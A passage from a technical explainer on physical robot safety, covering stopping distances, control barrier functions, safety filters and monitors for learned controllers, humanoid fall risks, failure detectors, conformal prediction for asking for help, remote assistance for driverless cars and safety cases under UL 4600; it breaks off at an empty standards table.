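Fixed limits can make a robot very slow. If it can't detect which part of the body it might hit, or whether the person could be trapped, its speed limit has to be set for the worst case. For the Franka arm this is 0.10 m/s, so reaching 60 centimetres across a table takes six seconds. At 1.69 m/s, the limit for contact with a person's forearm, it would take less than half a second. Better sensing allows the higher speed, but the person's safety then depends on the sensors being right.

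### Slowing and stopping as people approach

A robot can also avoid contact by stopping before anyone reaches it. The required distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + ½*v*ᵣ*t*ₛ

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the robot takes to react and *t*ₛ the time it takes to stop. The last term assumes steady braking.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that half-second. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. The gap between them shrinks by 1.1 metres, mostly because of the person's movement.

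Engineers then add allowances for error. If the sensors can misjudge a person's position by 10 centimetres, the distance grows by the same amount. If the sensors track the person's chest, allowing for an outstretched arm could add most of a metre.

The next table shows the effect on floor space. It assumes an arm that reaches 0.8 metres in every direction and always brakes as hard as in the example. The arm itself sweeps about 2 square metres.

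| Robot speed | Time to stop | Separation distance | Floor area where a person would stop the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.36 m | 4.2 m² |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.58 m | 6.0 m² |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 1.1 m | 11.3 m² |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 2.44 m | 33 m² |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s nearly triples the floor area. Slow computation also increases the distance. If a large model needed one second to detect a person, the distance at 1 m/s would grow from 1.1 to 3.4 metres, more than the width of many kitchens.

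Enclosures also take up floor space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, chief business officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he means feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. Without enclosures, people can use the same floor as the robot, but the robot has to stop whenever they are on it.

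Stopping is a poor solution in a busy kitchen, where someone is nearly always within two metres. A robot can instead work fast while the room is empty and slow down to a speed that meets the force limits when someone comes close. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi cite research that combined the two methods in this way to keep robots productive.

### A simple backup for a learned controller

A robot needs a way to enforce limits on speed and distance when a learned controller commands a movement that would break them. One solution is the Simplex design, which pairs the learned controller with a much simpler backup whose behaviour engineers can verify. The learned controller normally runs the robot. Before each cycle, a switch checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe if the learned controller did the worst thing possible for one more cycle. If not, the backup takes over.

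Suppose an arm must not cross the edge of a worktop because people sit on the other side. The backup only brakes, at 2.5 m/s². At 1 m/s, the arm needs 20 centimetres to stop. The learned controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, and in that time it could accelerate the arm to 1.05 m/s. The arm would travel about 2 centimetres while accelerating and then need 22 centimetres to stop. The switch therefore has to hand control to the backup when the arm is just over 24 centimetres from the edge.

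The engineers need to verify the braking, the switch and the measurement of the arm's position, but not the learned model, however large it is, because the calculation already allows for the most dangerous output the model could give. They can also retrain the model without repeating the proof, provided the arm and its load stay the same.

The design works only if a safe backup exists and is simple enough to verify. Braking is a good backup for an arm fixed to a bench, but it may be a bad one when the arm is pressing on somebody's hand. A cautious switch may also trigger the backup so often that the robot gets little done.

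### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes a smaller intervention. Engineers choose a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the distance to a person minus the minimum distance allowed. Software then checks every command against the condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it stays at or above *h*₀e^(−*αt*), which never becomes negative.

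When the model's command *u*ₘ would break the condition, the software replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition. In symbols, it minimises ‖*u* − *u*ₘ‖² over all commands *u* that meet the condition. Engineers call this kind of software a safety filter.

Take a robot that moves along a straight line towards a person who is standing still. It has to stay at least 0.5 metres away, so *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance in metres. If the robot approaches at speed *u*, then *h* falls at the same rate, and the condition becomes

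*u* ≤ *αh*

Let *α* be 2 per second, and suppose the model always commands 1 m/s. At 1.5 metres the filter would allow up to 2 m/s, so it leaves the command unchanged. At 0.8 metres it cuts the speed to 0.6 m/s, and at 0.5 metres to zero. If the robot ends up at 0.4 metres, the filter makes it back away at 0.2 m/s.

The same method works for energy. Engineers can set *h* to the maximum safe kinetic energy minus the robot's current kinetic energy, and the filter will then keep the robot below the limit. A related method, the virtual energy tank, gives the controller a fixed budget of energy to put into the robot's movement. Zanella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controller learned by trial and error to do its task within such a budget. They also warn that too large a budget gives little protection, because the robot could release a dangerous amount of energy in a short burst.

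A filter usually disturbs the robot's work less than a backup that takes over completely, but it can still keep the robot from finishing a task. If a person asks for a cup and the filter holds the robot half a metre away, the robot may stand there indefinitely. The filter can also put the robot in positions that never appeared in the model's training data, where the model is more likely to make mistakes. The filter should still enforce the distance limit, but it won't prevent other mistakes, such as dropping the cup.

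### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that *h* stays positive is a piece of mathematics, and it applies to a real robot only if several assumptions hold.

The robot must be able to carry out the filtered command. In the example, slowing down from 1 m/s requires a deceleration of at most 2 m/s², which is possible for an arm that can brake at 2.5 m/s². From 2 m/s, the same filter would require 4 m/s², and the arm would overshoot. Engineers can fix this by including the braking distance in *h*, but they then need to know how well the robot brakes with a heavy pan in its gripper or on a wet floor.

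The filter also has to account for how people move. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes *u* ≤ *αh* − 1.6. At a distance of 0.8 metres, the robot would have to retreat at 1 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind it, no available command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. The robot could have avoided this by stopping earlier or keeping a way out, but that again requires more floor space.

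The hardest assumption to meet is that the measurements are right. If a camera overestimates the distance to a person by 10 centimetres, the robot stops 40 centimetres away instead of 50. Engineers can allow for an error of known size, but not for a child hidden behind a cupboard door, because the filter receives no distance to the child.

Many robots detect people with a trained model, so the safety filter's guarantee can depend on another learned system. Suppose a detector misses one approaching person in 10,000, and each of 500 robots has 50 people approach it every day. The fleet would miss two or three people a day on average. Most of them would probably walk past unharmed, but the filter would not have protected them. A separate sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object would detect some of the people the model missed, but it would also stop the robot for objects such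 as chairs.

### Humanoids that fall when the power goes off

An ordinary emergency stop immediately cuts power to the motors. This makes sense for an arm fixed to the floor, especially if its joints have brakes. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so the stop makes it fall. Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop. A humanoid standing with its motors on isn't fully safe either, because a computer fault or a flat battery could still make it fall.

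Safety equipment can create new hazards, as Agility Robotics found with its robot Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation build at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication with the controller failed.

Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot, a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. This is close to the Simplex idea. Agility also replaced the immediate power cut with a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot also stops this way if it loses communication.

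A controlled stop needs working motors, sensors and balancing software, so it doesn't help if one of these has failed. Makers also try to reduce the harm from falls, using padding and the falling controllers described earlier. New Equipment Digest's *Digit* says that one version of the robot could slow its fall with its arms. Other makers put a humanoid's upper body on a wheeled base, which can't climb stairs but can usually stand still without power. Agility kept Digit's legs, and every Digit it has sent to a customer works behind barriers.

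### Agility's Digit 5

On 15 September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without barriers. It is nearly six feet tall, weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and can lift 50 pounds (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres in a fall, it would release about 1,010 joules, more than twice as much as the 60 kg robot in the earlier example.

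Agility's humanoid robot uses AI and several kinds of sensor to look for people. When it detects someone, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. The response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves, and it has an independent safety controller.

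Sitting down is a sensible answer to the safe-state problem. A seated robot has less far to fall, and it can probably stay seated without power. But sitting takes time. If Digit needed 0.1 seconds to react and two seconds to sit, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover nearly 3.4 metres before it was seated. A robot almost six feet tall could hit someone about 1.8 metres away if it toppled. To be seated before anyone came within that range, Digit would have to start sitting when they were more than five metres away.

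Agility doesn't seem to require Digit to sit down whenever someone comes near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit may stand still while somebody walks past. That avoids a collision, but the person is relying on the robot not to fall while they pass. This may be a reasonable risk if falls are very rare, since a robot that sat down for every passer-by would get little work done.

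Corners are harder, because the robot's sensors can't detect a person until they come into view, possibly only two metres away. Agility has partnered with FORT to extend Digit's safety system beyond the robot's own sensors. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT also provides a handheld device that lets a person on site stop a robot. A sensor on the far side of a corner could give Digit the extra seconds it needs to sit. But the warning would have to travel over a communication link, and Agility has already seen the effects of a failed link. The handheld device is slower, because somebody has to notice the danger and press the button.

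Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, then a senior executive at the company, distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time. Digit 5 could therefore meet Agility's goal and still be unsuitable for helping someone out of a chair. The first customers will get it in mid-2027, so there is no record yet of how it behaves around people in ordinary work. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO 10218 excludes mobile platforms, so it doesn't cover Digit 5. A standard for balancing robots is still in preparation.

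### Pouring boiling water gently

The kettle described earlier can scald someone even if the robot obeys every limit on force, speed and distance. Water poured at 50 millilitres a second from a height of 30 centimetres pushes on a hand with a force of about 0.12 newtons. The specification's limit for a hand is 140 newtons, more than a thousand times as much.

Engineers could write a barrier function for this danger by setting *h* to the distance between the nearest hand and the stream, minus 30 centimetres. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect a moving hand and 0.4 seconds to tilt the kettle back, and the last of the water then takes 0.25 seconds to fall. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres in those 0.75 seconds, so the robot would have to stop pouring whenever a hand less than 1.5 metres away moved towards the stream. It could fill a teapot on an empty counter, but it would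 often have to stop while pouring tea for somebody at the table.

This function would cover only the kettle, and every other household danger would need its own. Engineers can enforce a limit mathematically once they have chosen *h*, but to decide what *h* should measure, they must understand what the action means in its setting.

Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit makes the broader claim that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decision-making (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). This seems too strong, because a person can run into the path of a robot that has decided everything correctly. The claim fits the kettle example better, since a robot that chose to pour only when nobody was at the counter would rarely need to stop suddenly.

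Engineers can sometimes remove a hazard without relying on the robot to recognize it. A hot-water dispenser that runs only when there is a mug under the spout would prevent most spills onto hands, whatever the robot's model commanded. The robot could still spill the water while carrying the full mug across the room, and a lid would help prevent that.

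## Monitors, safety training and calls for human help

A safeguard that stops a robot from pouring boiling water on a child's hand has to recognise the hand and the water, which in practice requires a learned model. Learned safeguards cover many more dangers than fixed limits do, but they also make mistakes and depend on their training data.

### Guardrails outside the main model

Kim, Chen and colleagues divide robot safety into three parts in their February 2026 position paper, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. The first two are the action safety and decision safety described earlier. The third is human-centred safety, which means that people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over a long period. For example, a robot that offers its owner the right cup from a safe distance may still startle them into spilling something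 if it comes up silently from behind.

Some researchers argue that a robot needs separate guardrails between its main model and its motors. In their design, a monitoring layer estimates the risk in what the main model perceives, plans and commands. A decision gate can reject a plan or ask the user what they meant, and an action gate can change or block a motor command. The main model must not be able to bypass either gate.

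Suppose a child walks towards a robot that is carrying a hot pan. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its gripper. In Kim and colleagues' design, the monitor responds to the danger by setting a larger minimum distance from the child, such as 1 metre instead of the usual 0.3 metres, which the action gate can enforce. The robot slows and puts the pan down farther from the child. A barrier function can enforce the distance, but a learned model has to recognise the child and the hot pan.

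The main objection is that a model trained end to end might learn safety better than added parts can enforce it. A guardrail often judges one command at a time, after the main model has chosen it, whereas a well-trained model could plan a route that never brings the pan near the child. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that judging single commands is a real weakness, because an action can be safe in itself and still leave no safe way to finish the task. But the paper also offers a fix that doesn't require retraining the model. When an alarm goes off, the software ranks the possible actions by how likely the robot is to finish safely after each one. In six simulated settings, this reduced a measure of unsafe behaviour by 1.9% to 57.5%, with little effect on the success rate.

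Kim and colleagues argue that safety training creates no barrier, because if the model chooses a dangerous action in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the robot from carrying it out. This argument is convincing for physical limits, which simple software can enforce. It is less convincing for decisions, because the decision gate would probably use a learned model too, and the same scene might fool both models. Kim and colleagues accept that models from different companies may share training data and therefore blind spots.

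Suppose the main model makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 tasks and the gate misses 1% of dangerous choices. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the gate instead misses half of the main model's dangerous choices, one gets through every 2,000 tasks.

### Detecting failures early

A failure detector monitors a robot as it works and estimates how likely the robot is to fail. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network that reads numbers from the last layer of a VLA, just before the VLA turns them into an action. To train it, the researchers ran several VLAs on a range of tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. The network learned to give higher scores to runs whose internal numbers resembled those of failed runs. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

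This can work on new tasks because failures at different tasks look similar inside the model. In one simulated run, the model's internal numbers moved into what the researchers call the "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. They also tested the detector on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. It raised the alarm in one example after the robot froze, and in another after an object slipped from the gripper.

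In simulation, two versions of the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 82% of the time on familiar tasks and 77–78% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The training labels recorded only whether the robot completed its task, so the detector was not trained to raise an alarm about a robot that washes the cup but scalds someone. Developers could train a similar network on harmful runs, but they have very few examples.

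Other detectors need no recorded failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) looks for internal numbers that are far from those seen in training, and for successive plans that differ for the same moment. Unfamiliarity alone is a poor warning sign. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) changed the lighting, camera position, wording or layout in 1,400 simulated runs, and the robot still succeeded in 751. A monitor that stopped the robot in every unfamiliar scene would have interrupted more successes than failures. The paper's own detector also uses the robot's movements, but its check for unfamiliar scenes runs only at the start of a task, so that check would miss a child who came in later.

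Predicting the type of failure also helps, because a robot should grip harder if a cup is slipping but ask a question if it has misunderstood an instruction. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector on a real robot identified the type of failure 54–57% of the time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks it was right 13–22% of the time, where guessing would have scored 20%.

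An alarm is useful only while the robot can still do something safe. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes PRISM, a monitor that warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for instance because it is holding something or standing on a slippery floor. The researchers built PRISM using simulations of rare dangerous states. An operator warned early can move the robot somewhere safer before an emergency.

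### KnowNo and conformal prediction

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. It should ask which one the person means, but the language model choosing its actions can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo to decide when to ask. The language model lists four possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. A statistical technique called conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold. If exactly one option reaches the threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

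Suppose the developers have nine past cases in which they know the right action, and they want the right action to reach the threshold at least 80% of the time. In those cases, the model gave the right action these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20

With *N* past cases and an allowed error rate of *ε*, the threshold is the value in this list at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up to a whole number. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.35. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, both reach the threshold and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.08, only the plastic bowl reaches the threshold and the robot picks it without asking.

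The method works because the new case comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones. If all ten cases are ranked from highest to lowest by the probability the language model gave the right action, the new case is equally likely to have any rank. Its right action falls below the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often.

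Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot settled on the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help. It asked for help in 67% of cases. It completed the task only 76% of the time, because a right plan can still fail when the robot carries it out. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 without running the robot. The plans were still right 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. The researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home should need to ask less.

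A target of 85% is far too low for preventing injuries, and stricter targets need many more cases. The position in the list can't be higher than *N*, so *N* has to be at least 1/*ε* − 1, which is 99 cases for an error rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the huge amount of testing that rare harms require. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and that the person gives the right answer.

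### Thresholds in unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have since applied conformal prediction to robots' movements as well as their plans. *SAFE* uses the scores of successful runs to set a threshold that changes during a task. If developers set the false-alarm limit at 10%, at most 10% of successful runs should ever set off the alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to find the moment when a failure begins. The guarantee on these thresholds covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Developers have to measure separately how many failures a detector catches.

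The guarantees also hold only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose the threshold of 0.35 came from well-lit kitchens, and in dim kitchens the right action scores below it 40% of the time. The robot would then leave out the right action twice as often as the guarantee allows, and the method would not reveal the problem.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. The score was F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector's average over nine thresholds was 0.41 with one VLA and 0.75 with another. An alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. A constant alarm gets a high F1 when most runs fail, as about 60% apparently did here, but this is still a poor result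 for the detector.

Including altered scenes and instructions in the detector's training and calibration raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81. That helps with changes the developers thought of, but they would still have to guess what else might differ in a customer's home.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A detector with a lower threshold catches more dangers but interrupts the robot more often. In a hypothetical example, a household robot with a detector does 100 tasks a day and meets a real danger once in 10,000 tasks.

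| Setting | Dangers caught | Safe tasks interrupted | Dangers missed per million tasks | False alarms per robot per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 10 | 5 |
| Quiet | 60% | 0.5% | 40 | 0.5 |

Even the quiet setting produces about 83 false alarms for every real one, because dangers are so rare.

A robot should stop when the probability of harm, *p*, times the cost of the harm exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless stop. If a scald costs $50,000, as in the earlier example, and a needless stop costs 50 cents, the robot should stop whenever *p* is above about one in 100,000. At these costs, the sensitive setting is by far the cheapest, at about $150,000 per million tasks, compared with $525,000 for the medium setting and $2 million for the quiet one. But an owner whose robot stops needlessly 20 times a day may well switch the detector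 off.

A detector trained on a few hundred runs also can't reliably tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000. Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by matching the robot's response to the risk. The robot could slow down at a weak warning, which adds a second or two, and stop only at a strong one. This is also safer when stopping is dangerous, as with the hot pan.

### Training the model to avoid danger

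Constrained training aims to make the main model choose fewer dangerous actions in the first place. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, a simulated robot earns a reward for completing its task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Training looks for the model with the highest average reward *R* whose average cost *C* stays within a limit *b*. In a simple form, it maximises

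*R* − *λ*(*C* − *b*)

where *λ* is the price of unsafe behaviour. If *λ* is 2, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward. The training software raises *λ* while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so developers don't have to guess the right price in advance.

The robot practised finding, picking up and fetching objects in scenes drawn from 150,000 simulated interiors. Training penalised it for five kinds of unsafe behaviour: getting stuck in tight corners, hitting obstacles it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile objects near its target, knocking down precariously placed things such as a knife on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues compared this training with FLaRe, which trains only for success.

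| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

This is the best evidence here for training safety into the model, because the robot became both safer and slightly more successful.

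However, a lot of unsafe behaviour remains. The robot still accumulated about eight units per fetching attempt, where one unit is typically a single unsafe moment. None of the five hazards involves the robot's own movement endangering a bystander, such as an arm swinging into someone. The limit applies to the average, so a model can meet it and still occasionally do something very dangerous. *VLSA* (2025) points out that this kind of training doesn't enforce a hard limit once the robot is at work.

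*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises average-cost methods for allowing some safety violations or making robots too cautious. Its model learns to estimate which situations the robot can still get out of safely. The robot pursues its task while it can easily recover, and concentrates on recovering when it is close to being unable to. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. But the safety scores used in training came from a vision-language model, so training doesn't penalise dangers that the vision-language model fails to recognise.

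Constrained training needs many examples of unsafe behaviour, so it is done in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to predict video of what would happen after each action, because trial and error on real robots is expensive and dangerous. But world models may predict accidents poorly, as described earlier.

The results support using training and guardrails together. Training reduces common dangers, so the guardrails are triggered less often. But it gives no assurance about rare dangers, so guardrails are still useful even if they cover only some of these.

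### Remote human help

A robot can call a remote worker for help when its software can't handle a situation. The only substantial figures on this come from driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the staff were in the Philippines. The assistants advise the car's software but don't drive.

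Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need this help. A US Senate inquiry in 2026 asked seven driverless-vehicle companies, and all refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without this figure, outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet's safety record depends on people.

Delay limits what remote staff can do in an emergency. The companies that answered gave average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those overseas. With a 250-millisecond delay each way, a car at 30 mph travels about 6.7 metres while a signal goes overseas and back. If the person then needs five seconds to understand the scene, the car travels another 67 metres. In the Cruise collision, the car was already dragging the pedestrian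 when remote staff connected.

The companies therefore keep the car's software in charge, except Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo's US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but the company says this has happened only in training (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Pulling over was also Cruise's fallback, so this works only if the software has understood what happened.

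Remote staff can also give bad advice. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, but this car did not reject the incorrect information.

The number of robots per staff member matters most when many robots need help at once. Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars requested help once an hour and each request took a minute. On average, 50 of the 70 staff would be busy, and most cars would get an answer quickly. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and 600 cars requested help at the same moment, the last would wait about eight minutes.

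The attention of remote staff is harder to measure. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, and the company requires fatigue training, makes them leave their desks during breaks and restricts personal devices. These rules help, but someone who has dismissed 83 false alarms may not look closely at the next one.

Household robots could need many more people to answer their questions. If a robot does 100 tasks a day, asks for help with 67 of them, as in the KnowNo kitchen test, and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person on an eight-hour shift could serve about 14 robots. If it asks for help with ten, that person could serve 96. The owner can answer many of the questions, such as which bowl to use. If a child reaches under the kettle while the robot is pouring, nobody can answer in time, so the robot has to stop first and ask afterwards.

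## Safety cases, standards and liability

Somebody has to judge whether force limits, monitors, test results and remote staff together make a robot safe enough to sell. Many engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why these would establish the main claim. Each smaller claim has its own evidence, such as a force measurement or a set of trials.

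If no test covers an important danger, the gap should show up in a safety case as a claim without evidence. A folder of test reports can look impressive despite the same gap.

### A robot that fetches drinks

A hypothetical home robot weighs 25 kg, moves on wheels and has one arm. It brings drinks from the kitchen to people in other rooms. The maker's top claim is that, under stated conditions, the robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million fetches. If 10,000 robots each fetch ten drinks a day, this allows up to three or four serious injuries a year.

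The conditions are that the floors are level, the drinks are no hotter than 50°C, the cups are plastic and have lids, and no child under five is in the home. These conditions make the claim easier to defend, but it holds only while they are met. A grandchild may visit, so the maker has to either show that the robot will notice a small child and stop work, or drop the condition about children and defend a harder claim.

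| Sub-claim | Serious injuries allowed per 100 million fetches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't hit anyone hard enough to injure them seriously | 2 | Force measurements with the motors at full power |
| The robot doesn't topple onto anyone | 1 | Push and tilt tests with the arm stretched out |
| Spills don't scald anyone or make them fall | 2 | Tests of a thermometer that blocks hot drinks, and spill counts from trials in 300 homes |
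| The robot brings only liquids that are safe for that person to drink | 5 | 3,000 staged trials with cleaning fluid next to the juice, and no wrong choices |

The allowances add up to ten per 100 million fetches, which matches the top claim. But the table omits the danger of people tripping over the robot in the dark, which is probably more common than toppling. A safety argument can cover every listed danger correctly and still fail because of one that nobody thought of.

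The first two sub-claims rest mainly on the robot's weight, shape and motors, so their evidence still holds after retraining. The sub-claim about choosing the right drink is the weakest because it depends on a learned model. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without an error show with 95% confidence that the robot picks the cleaning fluid at most once in 1,000 times when the bottle is next to the juice. If every such mistake causes a serious injury, the trials support the sub-claim only if the robot meets this arrangement in fewer than one in 20,000 fetches, but in a home that keeps both bottles on the same shelf, it meets it every time.

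The maker would need about 60 million clean trials to cover that home by testing alone. An easier solution is to let the robot take drinks only from a closed rack that the owner fills. Much of the claim then depends on the owner rather than the model. But a glass of milk from the rack could seriously harm a guest with a milk allergy, so the maker would still need evidence that the robot takes account of who is drinking.

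### UL 4600

The best-known standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, which covers driverless vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US product-safety organisation, published it in April 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the third edition, which added trucks.

UL 4600 covers the quality of the safety argument and includes no driving test or maximum crash rate. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the engineer whose reconstruction of the Cruise collision appears earlier, in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The 281-page standard lists topics that a developer has to address, including foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors.

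Older car standards cover hardware and software faults and functions that work poorly. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these standards are insufficient for highly automated driving, partly because learned models behave probabilistically. Looking for faults also isn't enough when the design itself is wrong, as in the Cruise collision. A safety case should include a claim about what the car does after a collision, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

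The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a developer can meet all of them and still sell an unsafe vehicle. Design teams are expected to add topics of their own, and a maker of home robots would have to add many. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition used light road vehicles as its example, although many of its prompts also apply to other autonomous systems.

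### When the authors believe their own argument

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually know the conclusion they want before they start. They work for a company that hopes to sell the robot, so they look for evidence that it is safe. Weak evidence can be hard to spot in a long document with hundreds of references.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The plane's recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his official 2009 review that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

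Independent review, which supporters of safety cases recommend, helps only if the reviewer examines the substance of the argument. Having an independent adviser was not enough on the Nimrod project. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts inside the development team make the substantive technical assessment. An auditor could therefore confirm that 3,000 trials support the drinks robot's fourth sub-claim without checking whether the bottles looked like those in real kitchens. The developer also doesn't have to publish the case. A more useful reviewer would look for situations in which the argument fails, for instance by walking through a dark flat with the robot parked in the hallway.

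The other reply is to keep checking the argument after the robot is on sale. The drinks robot's safety case assumes that cleaning fluid stands beside the juice less than once in 20,000 fetches. A fleet making 100,000 fetches a day should report this at most five times a day. If it reports 50, the assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, and the maker can find out within a day, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

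The count misses some errors, because a robot that mistakes cleaning fluid for juice won't report it. To find these errors, people would have to check a random sample of the robot's images, which owners may not want to share. Live tracking is still the stronger of the two replies, since it tests the argument against events that its authors don't control. Abandoning safety cases wouldn't prevent wishful thinking either. A company that launches a robot because its engineers feel generally confident makes the same assumptions, but doesn't write them down where outsiders can find them.

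### Which standards cover which robots

UL 4600 covers the argument that a system is safe. Other standards set safety requirements for particular kinds of robot, and which one applies depends on where the robot works and how it stays upright.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
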